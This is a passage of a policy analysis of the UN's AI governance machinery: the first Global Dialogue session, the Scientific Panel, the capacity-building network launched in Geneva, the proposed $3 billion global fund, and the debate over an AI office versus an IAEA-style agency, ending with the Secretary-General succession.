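The first Global Dialogue, on 6 and 7 July, had no power to prescribe anything, although Ressa had told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva". Delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In the opening session, recorded in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, welcomed nearly 4,000 participants. He said the aim was to understand differences, not eliminate them, and to find areas of convergence.

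Accounts differ on the American role in the dialogue. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, refer first to the "absence of the United States" and then to its decision to stay outside or peripheral to the process. The second description is more accurate, because the United States attended, but only at working level. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke at the dialogue about adoption and economic growth.

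The consultations before the meeting drew more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking matters for the next session because only they will negotiate its common understandings.

The main product was an 18-page summary that the co-chairs published on 8 September, as the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) explains. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw convergence:

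- AI's promise for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity
- the need for investment and cooperation to narrow gaps in computing power, data and skills
- protection of human rights, and of children in particular
- the need for international cooperation, with the UN as a place to convene it

Few governments would object to any of these, and none had to sign the summary. The meeting produced no binding rules. The resolution's list of topics for the Dialogue also leaves out the Advisory Body's idea that governments report serious AI incidents to one another.

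A more practical proposal was a "Dialogue of Dialogues" to link existing AI initiatives. Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which Chatham House thinks could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting. Chatham House accepts that this could not constrain the United States or China, but expects it to reduce friction among other countries.

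Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to move towards mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines. They argue that researchers have already documented many of the harms and that more discussion will not by itself produce action. Their diagnosis is persuasive, but enforcement would need a new mandate. Governments spent eleven months negotiating the current mandate, which provides only for discussion.

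### The steps each body has passed

The Scientific Panel has a mandate, members and a first report. It has raised enough money to start work, but governments gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue its own budget. They asked the Secretary-General to support both "within existing resources and mandates" and invited voluntary contributions. The panel's next annual report is due for the 2027 Dialogue. Before then, the panel plans to issue briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work.

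The Global Dialogue has a mandate, has held its first session and has new co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. It has not yet produced a text that governments have agreed on. The second session, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will test whether it can. The co-chairs must seek "common understandings" on priorities for international AI governance, which will inform a review of the Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. Member states may also decide during that session whether the Dialogue or the scientific panel continues.

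## The capacity network, the global fund and the AI office

The capacity network and the global fund needed others to provide money or lend computing power, and the Advisory Body wanted the AI office to help organise both. By December 2026, the network had opened on a small scale, and the fund had a target but no visible money. ODET, which covers digital policy in general, was doing part of the work intended for the AI office.

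### What the network would offer

The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI started from a shortage of computing power. None of the 100 most powerful computing clusters able to train large AI models was in a developing country. The members acknowledged that this was a rough measure, because most such machines lack the specialised chips that advanced AI needs. They also knew of a company in the global South that had spent $70 million on one three-month training run.

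In a survey for the Advisory Body, about 70 experts rated 13 possible obstacles to poorer countries' use of AI. Weak infrastructure and a lack of computing power ranked highest, and the absence of international governance and standards ranked lowest. The survey took place in August 2024, too late to shape the recommendations much, but its results support the decision to offer poorer countries more than participation in meetings.

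The network's centres, ideally one or two in each region, would train public officials in AI governance and give researchers and social entrepreneurs access to trainers, data and shared computers. Users could test ideas in controlled settings called "sandboxes", take online courses or hold a fellowship at a university or technology company.

The Advisory Body suggested that the centres could lend spare time on existing machines, which sometimes stand idle, instead of relying on one large UN computing centre. The members called this a "distributed-CERN", after the European physics laboratory where many countries share equipment. Lending computing time is harder than running courses because different machines do not always work together, and urgent jobs such as weather forecasts would still need priority.

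### The network that opened in Geneva

The Compact left the network out, but Guterres brought it back in July 2025. In the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (A/79/966, 2025), he invited member states to create centres and offer them to a UN-supported network. Institutions could then join by signing a cooperation framework, without another General Assembly vote.

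The network launched in Geneva on 5 July 2026, the day before the Global Dialogue opened. According to Fudan University's *联合国支持的人工智能能力发展网络正式成立，中国这一中心牵头筹备* (2026), it has members from 19 countries and organisations. The signatories at the ceremony came from Brazil, Cambodia, China, Ethiopia, Germany, Guinea, India, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Vietnam and the African Union. Guterres calls it the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building.

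The membership comes fairly close to the regional spread the Advisory Body wanted. But Fudan names no American institution among the signatories, and the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. Members outside China can draw on only part of the remaining 10%.

Fudan's AI governance centre prepared the network together with institutions from Senegal and India. It also led work on the interim secretariat and the detailed rules, a job that the Advisory Body had intended for the AI office. Fudan is describing its own role here and may overstate it. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) had already noted concerns about China's growing influence at the UN as the United States pulled back. The organisers held their first in-person planning meeting in Chennai, and India's part in the preparations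 makes it harder to dismiss the network as a Chinese project.

The members plan to develop training courses, widen access to open computing and data, and exchange knowledge. These plans match much of the proposal. Fudan University gives no figures for computing time, students or budget in its account of the launch. Courses will probably come first because they cost the least.

UN agencies already run many courses. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), a transcript of a session at the Global Dialogue, UNESCO's director-general said the agency's training and tools had reached more than 50,000 civil servants and court officials. The network would therefore add most by supplying computing power and data. But equipment is of limited use without basic infrastructure. El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the same session that some pupils had played solitaire on new government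 laptops because they could not get online.

The Scientific Panel has since published a brief on building AI capacity. According to the UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that access to AI does not guarantee that a country benefits. Systems often perform worse in languages with little training data, and in some of these languages users can bypass safety protections more easily. But countries do not have to build the most advanced models to benefit. The panel found documented benefits from using AI for specific tasks in health and agriculture, which is encouraging for a network of modest centres.

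### What the fund would pay for

The Advisory Body wanted the global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide", so that every country had a minimum ability to use and adapt AI. The fund would pay for shared computers, testing tools, data sets and a library of models, partly through the network. One example was a small model that could train farmers in their own language. The members did not promise access to the most advanced computing resources, which even rich countries struggle to obtain.

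An independent board would run the fund, with members from governments, companies, philanthropy, civil society and UN agencies. Companies could give computing time or training instead of cash. The Advisory Body suggested learning from Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance, and from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, both of which pool money from many donors.

The proposed size of the fund changed several times. Lynch (2024) reported the first two figures below in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, based on documents that Devex had seen.

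| Date | Document or speech | Size of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Advisory Body's briefing to member states | $10 billion to start |
| April 2024 | Early draft of the Compact | $100 million to start |
| September 2024 | Final report | No total; "a relatively modest fund" |
| September 2024 | Adopted Compact | No fund; a request for voluntary financing options |
| July 2025 | Secretary-General's report A/79/966 | $1 billion to $3 billion |
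| February 2026 | Guterres's speech in New Delhi | $3 billion |

The United Nations marks the milestone as completed on *Objective 5.9*, its page tracking the Compact's request. The milestone was only to submit a report on financing options, so the UN could complete it without raising any money.

### The Secretary-General's estimate

In that report, Guterres sorted countries into five tiers. Countries in tier 0, "AI nascent", have little computing power or expertise, and their electricity is often unreliable. Those in tier 4 develop their own large models. He estimated that $1 billion to $3 billion could move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 in two to four years. Private investors have little reason to finance these countries because the expected returns are too low for the risk.

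Other funders had announced much larger sums, including a $60 billion fund for Africa. But several of these announcements did not identify the source of the money, and 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might receive none of it.

The United Nations counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked developing or small island states. If the fund divided $3 billion equally among them, each would get about $33 million, less than half the cost of the training run the Advisory Body mentioned. The fund would start with a smaller group, so the first recipients could get more, but still only enough for basic skills and modest computers.

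Guterres also changed how the fund would be run. Donors, UN bodies and other interested groups, including recipients, would sit on a steering committee, and independent experts would assess proposals. Civil society would give its views through an advisory group, whereas the Advisory Body had wanted it on the board. The fund would close once it had met its goals.

To raise money, he suggested that large technology platforms donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion in transactions at the higher rate and $30 trillion at the lower. His precedent was a charge on airline tickets that had raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency. Although that charge was compulsory, it had raised less than the fund's target in almost two decades.

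Another option was to sell bonds, which would raise cash from investors immediately and let donors repay them over time. This method nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years, but only because governments had made legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years. Creditors could also cancel a country's debts if it spent the savings on AI. Both options require a financial commitment from governments.

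### The $3 billion appeal

In *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, Guterres chose $3 billion, the top of his range, and told the New Delhi summit that this was "less than one percent of the annual revenue of a single tech company". That is true only of a company with annual revenue above $300 billion. Amazon and Apple exceed that, but most technology companies do not.

The comparison also sets a multi-year fund against one year's revenue. Over four years, $3 billion comes to $750 million a year, or 1% of the revenue of a company that takes in $75 billion a year. The industry could clearly afford it. Guterres argued that companies should pay because wider use of AI would benefit them too, but a company could let others pay and still gain the new customers.

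António Guterres said that the General Assembly had "encouraged" him to call for the fund, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). In the Compact, governments had only asked him for options.

Pledges to the global fund are hard to find. Hickok and colleagues list the fund among the initiatives that Guterres announced in Geneva in July 2026, but they don't name a donor or an amount raised. In September 2025, Chatham House warned of "substantial barriers" to launching it, including American cuts to UN funding.

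### Why the Advisory Body chose an office over an agency

In 2023 Guterres raised the idea of an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The Advisory Body saw limits to the nuclear comparison, in addition to the expense and the lack of a case for enforcement powers. Nuclear inspectors look for specific materials, many of them under state control, whereas AI has a very wide range of uses and companies hold many of its most powerful capabilities. The Advisory Body was more interested in the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up to fight money laundering. It is not based on a treaty, but governments review one another's controls, and countries that fall short damage their reputations. An AI body could put some pressure on governments in the same way before they agreed to a treaty.

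The Advisory Body described three developments that might justify an agency:

- the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", meaning AI far beyond human abilities

The agency might then set safety standards, monitor dangerous systems, investigate incidents, check compliance and coordinate emergency responses.

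The members feared that governments might respond too late if they waited for a threat to appear. They suggested that the scientific panel study the question in its quarterly digests and that governments use the dialogue to share information about incidents, but resolution 79/325 provides for neither.

The Scientific Panel can still describe warning signs, as it did in its preliminary report. But no UN body is responsible for deciding whether such evidence amounts to a "prospect" of uncontrollable AI, and member states have not agreed on what would make them reconsider creating an agency.

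Instead of an agency, the Advisory Body proposed a "light and agile" office that would report directly to the Secretary-General. It did not say how many staff the office would have, but UN bodies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) would lend some of them. The members expected one shared office to cost less than separate support for each new institution. They also liked that agreed procedures for funding and administration already existed in the Secretariat.

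The first-year workload looks heavy for a small office. Its staff would recruit the scientific panel, support the dialogue, design the network and the fund, classify AI risks and report to governments every quarter. The Advisory Body also wanted the fund to finance its first projects within six months.

### Objections to a larger Secretariat role

The Biden administration opposed this kind of expansion before the final report came out. Lynch describes a confidential American paper from April 2024 that called any proposals for new panels, funds or mechanisms "premature". The United States wanted existing agencies to handle AI in their own fields, such as the Food and Agriculture Organization in food security. It was willing to work through the UN, and had just sponsored a General Assembly resolution on AI with more than 120 co-sponsors, but it did not want the UN at the centre. Because American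 resistance predates the second Trump administration, a change of president might not end it.

Some UN agencies had their own reasons to resist. Diplomats told Lynch that UNESCO and the ITU believed they were already doing what Gill, the Envoy on Technology, proposed.

In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, criticised a draft of the final report that had leaked in July. He argued that the draft would make the Secretariat a "superstructure" over work that smaller groups could do faster. The G7 had already agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and 53 countries had joined a group supporting the G7 process. Kerry wanted the UN to concentrate on spreading access to AI and building skills. He thought an AI office might make sense as a facilitator but not as a policymaker.

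Kerry is persuasive about speed but less so about representation. He lists 19 countries from the global South that took part in at least one of the smaller efforts, but only Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda among them are African. The Advisory Body had found that 48 African states were in none of the seven initiatives it examined. The Center on International Cooperation argues that the UN has the advantage of including every country on formally equal terms, though this also makes ambitious agreements hard to reach.

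Kerry could probably accept a narrower case for the office. Somebody needs to notice when UN agencies duplicate each other's work or all neglect a problem, and an office could do that without making policy.

The Advisory Body kept much of what Kerry had criticised. Its final report still called the need for global governance "irrefutable" and wanted the standards exchange to evaluate other organisations' standards. But it also described the AI office as "glue" between institutions and accepted that the UN should sometimes "step aside", which is close to Kerry's idea of a facilitator.

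Since the March briefing, the members had dropped the $10 billion figure and moved the proposed standards forum into the UN.

### How ODET took on part of the work

The Envoy's office became ODET, the broader digital office that governments had requested in the Compact. Gill, a former member of the Advisory Body, stayed in charge and went on to carry out several of its proposals.

Besides its work for the Scientific Panel, ODET led the financing report and helped set up the capacity network. It shares the Global Dialogue's secretariat with the Secretary-General's Executive Office, the ITU and UNESCO, according to the United Nations (2026). This gives the ITU and UNESCO less reason to compete with ODET over responsibilities. But the Advisory Body had wanted the UN to speak "with one voice" on AI, and that is harder when four offices share the work.

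Funding departs further from the proposal. The Advisory Body had counted on the Secretariat's established arrangements, but Chatham House reported in 2025 that ODET would apparently depend on voluntary contributions for its work on the panel and the dialogue. Some of the money could come from technology companies, and some experts worried that this would weaken the new bodies' independence.

### Budget cuts and the next Secretary-General

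American funding cuts have badly hurt the UN, as the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The cuts will probably make ODET rely more on donors. The Advisory Body had hoped to keep the AI office cheap by having other UN agencies lend it staff, but the cuts make this harder too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Will Be the Next UN Secretary-General?* lists internal reform and funding problems among the challenges facing Guterres's successor.

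An office that reports directly to the Secretary-General has influence only while the Secretary-General cares about its work. Guterres convened the Advisory Body, revived the network and campaigned for the fund, but his term ends on 31 December 2026. By 4 December the Security Council had held ten straw polls without agreeing on a successor.

Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica, the UN's trade chief, led the latest poll with 11 votes in favour and four against. Two of the votes against came from permanent members of the Council, any of which can veto a candidate. The Advisory Body had wanted Grynspan's agency, UNCTAD, to help steer the UN's work on AI, but we can't infer from that whether she would support the fund.

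Some diplomats expect a senior UN official to take over temporarily if the Council misses the deadline. A caretaker could keep ODET running and leave the network to its members, but would struggle to persuade governments and companies to contribute $3 billion.
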